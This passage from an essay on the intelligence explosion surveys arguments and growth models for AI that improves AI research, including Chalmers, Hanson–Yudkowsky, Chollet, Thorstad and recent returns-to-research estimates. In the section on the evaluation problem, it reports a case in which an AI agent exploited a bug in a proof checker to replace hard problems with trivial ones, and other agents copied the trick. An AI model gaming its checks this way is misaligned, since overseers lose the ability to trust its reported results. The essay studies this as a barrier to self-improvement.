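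Such a workforce could become cheap quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So even if the owners of the first AGI could afford to run only one copy, ten years later they could run about a million for the same money.

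Chalmers uses a similar argument against McDermott. He argues that even if AI systems were close to the limit of how clever an algorithm can be, speed and numbers might produce a being that achieved in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks the gap between that being and us would be at least as large as the gap between a person and a dog. The example supports him less than it seems to, because much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building enormous plants to separate uranium and produce plutonium, which faster thinking could not have done in a second.

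It is less clear whether the copies together would be more capable than a crowd. Human groups outperform individuals because their members work in parallel and differ from one another. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's AI groups often gain from parallel work, but that their specialisation tends to be superficial. They consider it an open question how much near-identical models can gain from working together, and on which tasks. A million copies can test a million drug candidates at once, but if a proof needs forty insights, each dependent on the one before, they may not find it much sooner than a hundred copies would. Still, the argument from copying does not rely on the proportionality thesis, so people who reject Good's reasoning need a separate answer to it.

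### DeepMind's four routes

Genewein and colleagues treat running more copies as one part of scaling, a route that also includes training bigger models on more data. If intelligence is fundamentally a search through possible explanations and plans, more computing power allows more search and so produces more intelligence. But brute-force search fails at almost anything harder than a toy problem. Chess engines play well because they use good rules of thumb to choose the tiny fraction of possible games they examine. Such built-in assumptions make search practical, but they can also limit how good the system gets, in which case more computing power stops helping until someone has a better idea.

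New paradigms, the report's next route, are therefore as much a complement to scaling as an alternative to it. A new architecture or a different kind of chip might use data or energy much more efficiently. But nobody can forecast such advances, because they depend on ideas that no one has had yet.

Superintelligence could arise from a collective of many AGI systems that works something like a fully automated corporation or a market. One company might organise the systems deliberately, or they might come together because each does better by specialising and trading with the others, in which case the resulting superintelligence might have no designer.

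The remaining route, recursive improvement, includes more than machines rewriting their own code. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms by analogy with human history. AI systems can improve the designs of their successors, as genetic evolution improved brains. They can also produce proofs, tools and training data for later systems to build on, as people do with culture. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, reached superhuman level in this way without changes to its design. Finally, systems can divide their labour and use the time and resources this saves to specialise further. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, even with access to all the physics books he wanted.

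Ord distinguishes between having more AI systems and having smarter ones, a distinction that many discussions of the loop miss. Several recent mathematical models describe AI systems that come to need less computing power to run, so the same chips can support more of them. He calls this an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion, because none of the systems need to become smarter. This adds a feedback loop to the argument from copies. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

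Chalmers's argument needs all of its premises to be true, whereas any one of the four routes would lead to superintelligence if it went far enough. But the routes aren't independent, because they could all fail for the same reason. All of them need a great deal of computing power, for example.

### One machine or a whole economy

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about these possibilities on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find a few deep insights, reach the point where its AI could improve itself, and then overtake the rest of the world, perhaps in weeks or less. He argued from human evolution that a modest change in the design of a mind can have huge effects, since people and chimpanzees have a fairly recent common ancestor and similar brains, but only people have been to the Moon.

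Hanson attributed the same history to culture. He thought people pulled ahead because they could pass on what they learned, and innovations accumulated across whole populations. He expected a capable AI to consist mainly of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill. A team that discovered one could seldom keep it to itself for long, because rivals would buy it, copy it or work it out themselves. He therefore expected AI to advance across the economy as a whole, with no project very far ahead.

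Hanson still expected growth to accelerate. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and doubles about every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to a few months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the acceleration would happen inside one machine or across a society of machines.

Hanson and Yudkowsky did not persuade each other, and events since then have partly supported both. Several companies have stayed close to one another at the frontier, much as Hanson would have expected. But they got there with a few general learning methods rather than many separately engineered skills, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Their main disagreement is still open because the sudden jump Yudkowsky expected depends on AI taking over AI research, which has not yet happened.

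### Chollet and Thorstad against explosive growth

François Chollet, creator of the software library Keras and then a researcher at Google, developed the appeal to culture into a general objection. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a civilisation as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body would not develop human intelligence, and would probably soon die. Most people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve anything exceptional, which suggests to Chollet that circumstances limit them more than their brains do. He also argued that no individual has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own, and that if people build a superhuman AI, it will be the work of civilisation as a whole over many generations.

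He also argued that science already improves itself, since its discoveries give scientists better tools, but that it hasn't exploded. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, but in his judgement progress has been roughly linear, because each field gets harder and researchers struggle to keep up with one another's work.

Chollet denies line 3 of Chalmers's argument, at least for a single machine improving itself in isolation. But AI systems needn't be isolated. Chalmers's reply to Heylighen and Nunn, that designers can give AI a body and a culture, is stronger now that language models absorb much of what civilisation has written down. Copies that pass tools and results to one another would also have their own culture. Chollet also understates the brain's importance. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human family gets much the same environment as the children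 but never learns to read. The scientific workforce has grown slowly because each scientist takes about twenty-five years to raise and educate. If Chollet is right, superintelligence will come from many systems over a longer period, and he gives little reason to think that it can't happen.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more systematic case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He objects to the assumption that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to far exceed human intelligence. He argues that such growth is so unusual that its proponents need very good evidence for it, and he does not think Good, Chalmers or Bostrom provides any. He also gives reasons to doubt that it would happen. Good ideas become harder to find, a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and the laws of physics limit hardware. In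 several fields, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady improvements in performance.

Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption, and that in finite systems such growth normally levels off into an S-shaped curve. They disagree about how much it matters that ideas get harder to find. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Human society needed decades to supply them, but a company whose researchers were AIs could start 18 times as many copies within hours by taking chips away from other work, or wait a little over a year until the same budget could run that many. The extra copies would help only with the thinking, however, since somebody would still have to carry out the experiments.

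Thorstad has the stronger argument about the burden of proof. Predicting an accelerating loop that runs through many orders of magnitude requires strong evidence, and a comparison between Turing and the average person doesn't provide it. But he objects to acceleration, and a society of AI systems could reach the DeepMind report's threshold for superintelligence at a steady rate. An S-shaped curve also gives his case little support unless there is some reason to think that it flattens near the human level.

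Some sceptics rely on the historical record instead. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody has observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that people made every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025. AI has since taken on a larger share of the research. But even in November 2025, this record was weak evidence against Good, because he was describing machines more capable than any person. It is stronger evidence against those who expected self-improvement to accelerate rapidly while AI was still well below human level.

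### What a machine can learn from people

Genewein and colleagues discuss several bottlenecks, of which the "abstraction barrier" comes closest to a reason why superintelligence might never arrive. Their co-author Alexander Lerchner proposed the hypothesis. Current models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. The models are excellent at recombining these concepts but may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Lerchner thinks that computation alone can't discover basic concepts, and that it needs an agent with experience to connect symbols to physical reality.

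The report illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. It considers it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus or the concept of electromagnetism. Demis Hassabis has proposed a milder test of whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could have come up with general relativity. He says today's systems could not. Even AlphaGo's most famous move, which astonished professional players in 2016, was a discovery within a game that people had invented.

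The pre-Newtonian comparison is unfair in one respect, because no individual with a pre-Newtonian library would have reached quantum mechanics either. Thousands of people took about two and a half centuries to get there, and they ran experiments throughout. The example shows that text alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a machine with instruments, time and colleagues would fail. This wouldn't persuade someone who accepts Lerchner's stronger claim, that new concepts require conscious experience, but that disagreement is about consciousness, and no experiment with today's models will settle it.

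The report itself responds that a large collective might still become superintelligent even if no single system got past the barrier. Such a collective would meet a definition of superintelligence based on results, even if it worked quickly and tirelessly but produced few new concepts of the kind Einstein did. The barrier could therefore prevent one kind of superintelligence but not another. If systems can overcome the barrier by learning from raw observations, it would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, because they would have to check new concepts against the physical world.

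The evaluation problem arises for any system that improves by feedback, because a person or program has to judge whether each new version is better than the old one. Experts can do this while AI is below human level. Above that level, they may be unable to tell a brilliant answer from a plausible one, or may take so long that they slow the system's improvement. Automated graders are faster, but a capable system strongly optimized to score well will exploit their mistakes.

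Genewein and colleagues describe a case from 2026 in which researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. Proofs are about as easy to check as any kind of work, but one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheats. The researchers concluded that the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been given one.

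The evaluation problem has several possible remedies. AI systems can set problems for one another or compete directly, which is how programmers already compare chess engines that no person can beat. They can also work on open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where success is hard to fake but feedback is rare. Genewein and colleagues consider the evaluation problem one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement, and say that improvement might stall or go wrong without a solution. The problem probably wouldn't stop progress in every field at once. Systems could improve quickly in games, programming and formal mathematics, and more slowly in fields where it takes a long time to find out who was right.

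The "data wall" looks like the least serious of these difficulties. The report cites an estimate that model builders may run out of high-quality text later this decade, and models that train naively on their own output stop improving or get worse. But a model can use extra computing power to produce better answers than usual, and its successor can then learn to give such answers straight away. AlphaZero improved at board games in much this way. Models can also learn from simulations and from interactions with users. Genewein and colleagues think that the data wall may slow progress without stopping it. However, training on a model's own answers depends on telling good ones from bad, so outside games and mathematics a shortage of data can lead back to the evaluation problem.

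### Experiments, money and politics

The slow pace of physical experiments also limits research on AI itself. Factories have to build new chips, and even purely digital researchers have to train test models and wait for the results.

Chalmers quotes an argument from 1996 in which Yudkowsky ignored such delays. If computing speed doubles every two years of work and the computers do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many take place within four years. Yudkowsky later disowned the estimate. Ord points out that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a model or building a chip factory takes some minimum time. AI systems can choose their experiments better, run many at once and replace some with simulations, so that minimum may fall a long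 way. But the objection only concerns speed, since waiting for experiments has never prevented people from making progress and wouldn't prevent machines from doing so.

Money could be a harder limit. If each further gain requires several times the chips and electricity of the last, investors will keep paying only while AI earns enough to justify it. Genewein and colleagues think funding could become a major bottleneck if progress depends on scale alone, but a marginal one if progress comes mainly from better algorithms. They also list the possibility that neural networks, even with every current extension, are the wrong approach. That would mostly postpone AGI, and it has little bearing on what comes after.

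People might also decide to stop. The report says that accidents, military misuse or public anger could lead to a deliberate slowdown, but that economic and military rivalry could override it. In 2010 Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be a lack of will or active opposition, not a technical obstacle. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent human-level AI, the consensus was that it would not, because that would make another country more likely to build it first.

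## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Chalmers's argument depends on how much better each generation of AI is than the previous one at designing AI, which he had no way to measure. Economists have long studied the similar question of how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones, and in the last few years they and AI researchers have applied economists' methods to AI. People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it can often agree on the equation and disagree only about the values to put in it.

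Most of the models hold the number of chips fixed to see whether better software alone could keep AI improving AI. That would be a software-driven intelligence explosion, the subject of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much of the same work. Let R stand for research input, meaning how much research is going on at a given time. The economist Charles Jones proposed a relationship of this form in 1995 for technology in general:

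$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is A's growth rate, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. At 0.6, they would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0.5, every doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless research input rises to make up for it.

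Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Doublings take longer and longer if r is below 1. If it is above 1, each doubling of efficiency adds enough research to make the next one faster, so progress accelerates.

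The table works through two cases. In both, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 11.2 years | 41.8 years |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 14.9 years | Never |

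Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes growth would become infinite, since the equation would stop fitting reality well before that point. The table's finite rows are more useful. An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, because the time also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If the first doubling took three months instead of a year, all the times in the table would be a quarter as long. A millionfold gain would then take just under three years with λ at 0.6 and a little over ten with λ at 0.4. So showing that r is slightly below 1 would rule out runaway growth but not a very large gain within a decade.

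The papers differ in notation. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, and other authors write φ for 1 − β. The threshold is λ = β in each case.

### Estimates of the returns to research

When efficiency and research input both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Researchers can therefore estimate r without knowing λ or β separately.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors provided the best-known evidence that β is above zero in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated that chipmakers need 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep up the same pace of improvement, and found a similar pattern in other industries, including agriculture. This pattern, which sceptics such as Thorstad rely on, doesn't show that r is below 1. In roughly four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty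 times while research input doubled just over four times, which makes r for chips nearly 5. If AI systems could take over chip research and r stayed the same, progress would accelerate until something other than research held it up, even though each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

Teresa Fort and colleagues question the finding with more than four decades of data on American firms, according to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from EIG, a Washington think tank. They look separately at how many ideas firms get from research and how much growth firms get from ideas. If the problem is that firms get less growth from their ideas, research itself may not have become less productive. This objection matters less for AI software, because researchers can measure efficiency gains directly instead of inferring them from the growth of firms.

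In 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applied the method to AI by comparing the rate of software progress in several areas of computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists his own results beside the estimates published by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

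| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
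| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below it. Erdil's estimate is below 1, which is consistent with his doubts about the strong form of the loop in his debate with Kokotajlo. With β at 0.5, his figure would make each doubling take about 6% longer than the one before. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models would make each doubling about 27% shorter than the one before, so an infinite series of doublings would take less than four times as long as the first.

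These studies mostly count researchers, but laboratories were also buying more computing power for experiments every year. If some of the progress came from the extra experiments, dividing by staff growth alone makes r too high. For example, Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86 (both in natural logarithms, so 0.86 means a bit more than doubling). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the growth of both research staff and experimental computing power at about threefold a year, or 1.10 in logarithms. Dividing by 1.10 instead lowers r from 1.07 to 0.84.

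### When experiments need chips

The simple equation lets research input rise as fast as the number of AI researchers. But AI researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. Economists represent this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$R = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

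K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity σ measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is below 1, each input limits what the other can achieve. If it is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers.

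Take equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. Both exponents become −1, and the formula simplifies to

$$R = \frac{2}{1/K + 1/L}$$

One unit of each input gives a research output of 1. Increasing labour alone to ten units raises output to 1.82, and a hundred units raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited AI labour only doubles research output. With λ at 0.6, this doubling makes progress about 1.5 times as fast at first, but the gain soon fades because ideas keep getting harder to find. With β at 0.5, growth would return to its old rate by the time efficiency had risen 2.3-fold.

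But the ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. With equal weights, unlimited labour multiplies research output by 4 when σ is two-thirds, by 16 when it is 0.8 and by 512 when it is 0.9. An elasticity below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration, but one of 0.9 would still allow an enormous burst of research. The debate about compute bottlenecks depends on how far below 1 the elasticity is, which is much harder to establish than whether it is below 1.

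In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derived the conditions for an explosion and tried to estimate the elasticity, σ. If σ is above 1, λ only has to exceed β, as in the simple equation. If σ is exactly 1, part of the progress is attributed to computing power, so λ multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed β. In the accelerating case above, with equal weights, that product would be 0.3 and β would be 0.5, so the acceleration would disappear. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since a fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

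Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 yearly observations in total. They reason that if computing power can easily replace researchers, a company will buy much more of it per employee when its price falls relative to salaries. On that basis they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means chips and researchers are close substitutes.

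They also tried a version that measures computing power by the number of experiments it allows near the scale of the best current models. Chips became cheaper, but models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies shifted their spending from staff towards computing power. If they were buying raw computing power, they were switching to something that had become cheaper, which suggests that it could take the place of people. But if they were buying near-frontier experiments, they were spending more on something even as it became more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

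| Sample or method | Raw computing power | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across these checks. That is true of the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column 0.89 is below 1 and the other estimates are above it. Its standard error is about 0.1, so chips and researchers could be either mild complements or mild substitutes.

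The data aren't good enough to show which of the two versions is right. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power each used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training. They took the ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of experiments. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, but a change in the ratio over the years would, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the near-frontier result badly wrong. Their headcounts also include people who don't do research.

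A better way to tell the two versions apart would be to test how well small experiments predict the behavior of large models. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, the same chips give them a thousand times as many useful experiments. In the growth model, a fixed advantage like this raises output without changing the condition for an explosion. But if AI researchers keep getting better at learning from small runs, the bottleneck keeps easing, and a model that assumes a fixed advantage would understate what they could do.

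### Tasks that hold up the rest

Factors other than computing power could also limit automated research. Charles Jones, who wrote *Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion* (2026) with Christopher Tonetti, argues that production resembles a chain, in which output depends on the weakest links. If AI makes most tasks almost free but people still have to do the rest, the human tasks come to determine the overall pace. His conclusion depends on how easily abundant output from the automated tasks can make up for scarce output from the others.

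Tadepalli applies a model of this kind to AI research. He objects that in the standard equation, enough weak researchers equal one strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. So he separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

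In his model, if AI can do a share α of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, research output rises to at most 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) times what human researchers could produce alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5, output can rise at most fourfold if half the tasks are automated, a hundredfold at 90%, and ten-thousandfold at 99%. Part of the gain comes from people moving to the tasks that remain. Weak links are therefore a severe limit if automation stalls at half the tasks, but a minor one if the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking.

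An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks. Tadepalli works out a returns ratio for each, and both ratios have to exceed 1.

His estimate for capability starts from METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. He attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to computing power. The lengths of the tasks in METR's test suite imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still requires people. With an elasticity between tasks of 0.61, the capability ratio is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency ratio is 1.07, as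 shown in the table above.

To allow for uncertainty in the inputs, Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of draws.

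His conclusion depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Explosions happened in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Three of the four sources he combines put that growth between 0.92 and 1.17 a year, while the fourth puts it at 0.09. The low figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training. If they are right, much of the apparent progress in software was progress in using more chips, and it would slow sharply if the supply of chips stopped growing.

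The capability estimate has a different weakness. Tadepalli has to assume that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes an expert, and that AI research resembles the software tasks that METR can time and score. A researcher may need only an afternoon to choose the next project, yet that choice could be harder for AI than a month of programming. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure would be a further obstacle. On the other hand, he counts better-than-human judgement about what to research only as a gain in efficiency, although it plays a large part in some fast-takeoff forecasts.

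### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole feedback loop without modelling every research task. In this loop, better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research improves the software. For each step, they take the elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, and they multiply the elasticities together. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in human labour or computing power.

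They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research input both seem to have grown about threefold a year. At that value, each doubling of efficiency must also double research productivity to keep progress from slowing, which requires a gain of roughly 15% per point. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Doubling efficiency would therefore raise research productivity by only about half, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.6.

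This suggests that the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself, but small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so 9% is enough to sustain an acceleration. A published estimate for small models is 1.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 42%. Companies have also begun to use far more AI labour, so research input may have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would also raise the threshold.

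In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Tadepalli considers the growth of efficiency the greatest uncertainty, so even researchers who use closely related models disagree about which number most needs measuring.

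Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could cause temporary spurts of growth. Suppose a process has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, and nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the other step. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast, no matter how capable the AI that rewrites it. A company's research could therefore accelerate for a year without starting an intelligence explosion.

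### Loops through chips and money

A loop with a strength of 0.6 is too weak to make growth explosive on its own, but AI could improve more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where advances in one make research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. In this model, growth can become explosive if the combined effects are strong enough, even if no single sector could cause it alone.

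Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10% improvement in software raises software's annual gain (the amount it improves each year) by 7% and that of chips by 4%. Suppose also that a 10% improvement in chips raises the annual gain in chips by 7% and in software by 4%. Software can't sustain an acceleration alone, because its annual gain rises by only 7% when software itself has improved by 10%, so its growth rate falls. The same is true of chips. But if both improve by 10%, the annual gain in each rises by 11%, and both growth rates go up.

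Cunningham and colleagues build on this result by adding economic loops, in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys chips for training, experiments and running AI researchers. They say it is self-evident that this already happens within individual companies, although laboratories still get most of their money from investors rather than customers. On their figures for the software loop, the economic loops would have to contribute about 0.4 to bring the total above 1. Nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved, such as how much a given gain in capability adds to output.

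These economic loops weaken the argument from compute bottlenecks, which assumes a fixed supply of chips. But companies need years to build chip factories and power stations, so the loops support eventual acceleration better than they support superintelligence within months of AGI. Cunningham and colleagues leave the loops out of their calibration partly because they expect them to be slower.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

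Ord's point about the minimum time each loop takes is also an objection to the standard equation, in which every tiny improvement feeds back into research immediately. He calls the length of one loop the generation time, and his conclusion depends on how far the generation time can fall.

The two treatments give different results when A starts at 1 and each turn of the loop adds A² to A. If feedback is continuous, A becomes infinite within the length of a single turn. If the system improves only at the end of each turn, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. It never becomes infinite, but with turns of three months it grows 1,806-fold in a year.

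Ord suggests that an explosion could plausibly begin at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as AI takes over and each turn gets shorter. Once some part of the process reaches a minimum time, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as the system approaches a limit. If each turn doubled A and the minimum were a month, A would grow 4,096-fold a year during the fast phase. Ord has shown that growth towards infinity is less likely than the standard models imply, but growth could still be fast enough to worry about.

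### Why the data don't settle it

All estimates of these quantities come from a period when people did most of the research and had more chips every year. Staff, computing power and efficiency all rose together, so it is difficult to work out which caused what. In a software explosion, AI would do the research with roughly the same chips, and the past may be a poor guide to how it would use them when they are scarce.

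The companies could supply some of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems that do research. They would also like to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories and what share of technical advances AI produces. To measure the compute bottleneck properly, a company could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and experimental computing power, then compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would move with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Ord wants laboratories to report their generation times.

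Even good data might not reveal the start of an explosion. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid without it. One study estimates that the efficiency of language models doubled about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the accelerating case above, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the next doubling would take about two and a half weeks less than the last, and nobody could detect that change when the interval is almost ten months wide.

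### From efficient software to superintelligence

Most of these models describe what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which the AI systems doing research become more numerous but not smarter. Whitfill and Wu note that explosive growth in intelligence follows only if one also assumes that an AI system's intelligence keeps rising without limit as its effective training compute rises. This assumption is unnecessary only for people who already believe that enough human-level copies amount to a superintelligence.

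Intelligence has no natural unit, so it is difficult even to state how quickly it would rise. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings (a measure of playing strength) have risen by a roughly constant number of points a year. That looks like linear progress, but the Elo scale is logarithmic, and the programs' odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. Two people could therefore agree on the result of every game and still disagree about whether progress was fast. The Epoch index raises the same problem. If every doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, an exponential rise in efficiency produces a steady rise in the score, without showing what 50 or 100 more points would enable a system to do.

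Some measures can even become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between its failures becomes infinite when it reaches 100% reliability, but this only means that it now does certain tasks perfectly. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is roughly this kind of measure, so an infinite horizon wouldn't show that a system was creative or learned quickly from experience.

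The abilities that drive the loop may also differ from those that make a system superintelligent. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to accelerate, and they may mostly be skills whose results are easy to check. Ord doubts that today's methods would succeed, even with unlimited effective compute, in fields where nobody can score the answers clearly. Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress on easily checked tasks might eventually improve performance on other tasks, but no one has measured by how much.

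The growth equations also don't determine where an explosion would end. A constant β makes each advance harder but never impossible, so A can rise forever. Ord lists several limits at which real systems might level off, including those of neural networks, silicon chips and the available training data. The first system to improve itself might also have defects that stop the process earlier. Two researchers could agree that r is well above 1 and that chips are plentiful, but still disagree about whether the process would stop just above the best human experts or far beyond them.

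## Measurements of AI doing AI research

The growth models depend on numbers that only the laboratories have, and the laboratories began to publish some of them during 2026. They cover how much research AI does, how long a task it can finish and how quickly new models improve. People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it cite the same figures, and both can do so accurately, because a company can automate a lot of its research without progressing faster, and can progress faster for a while without starting an explosion.

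### How much of the research AI does

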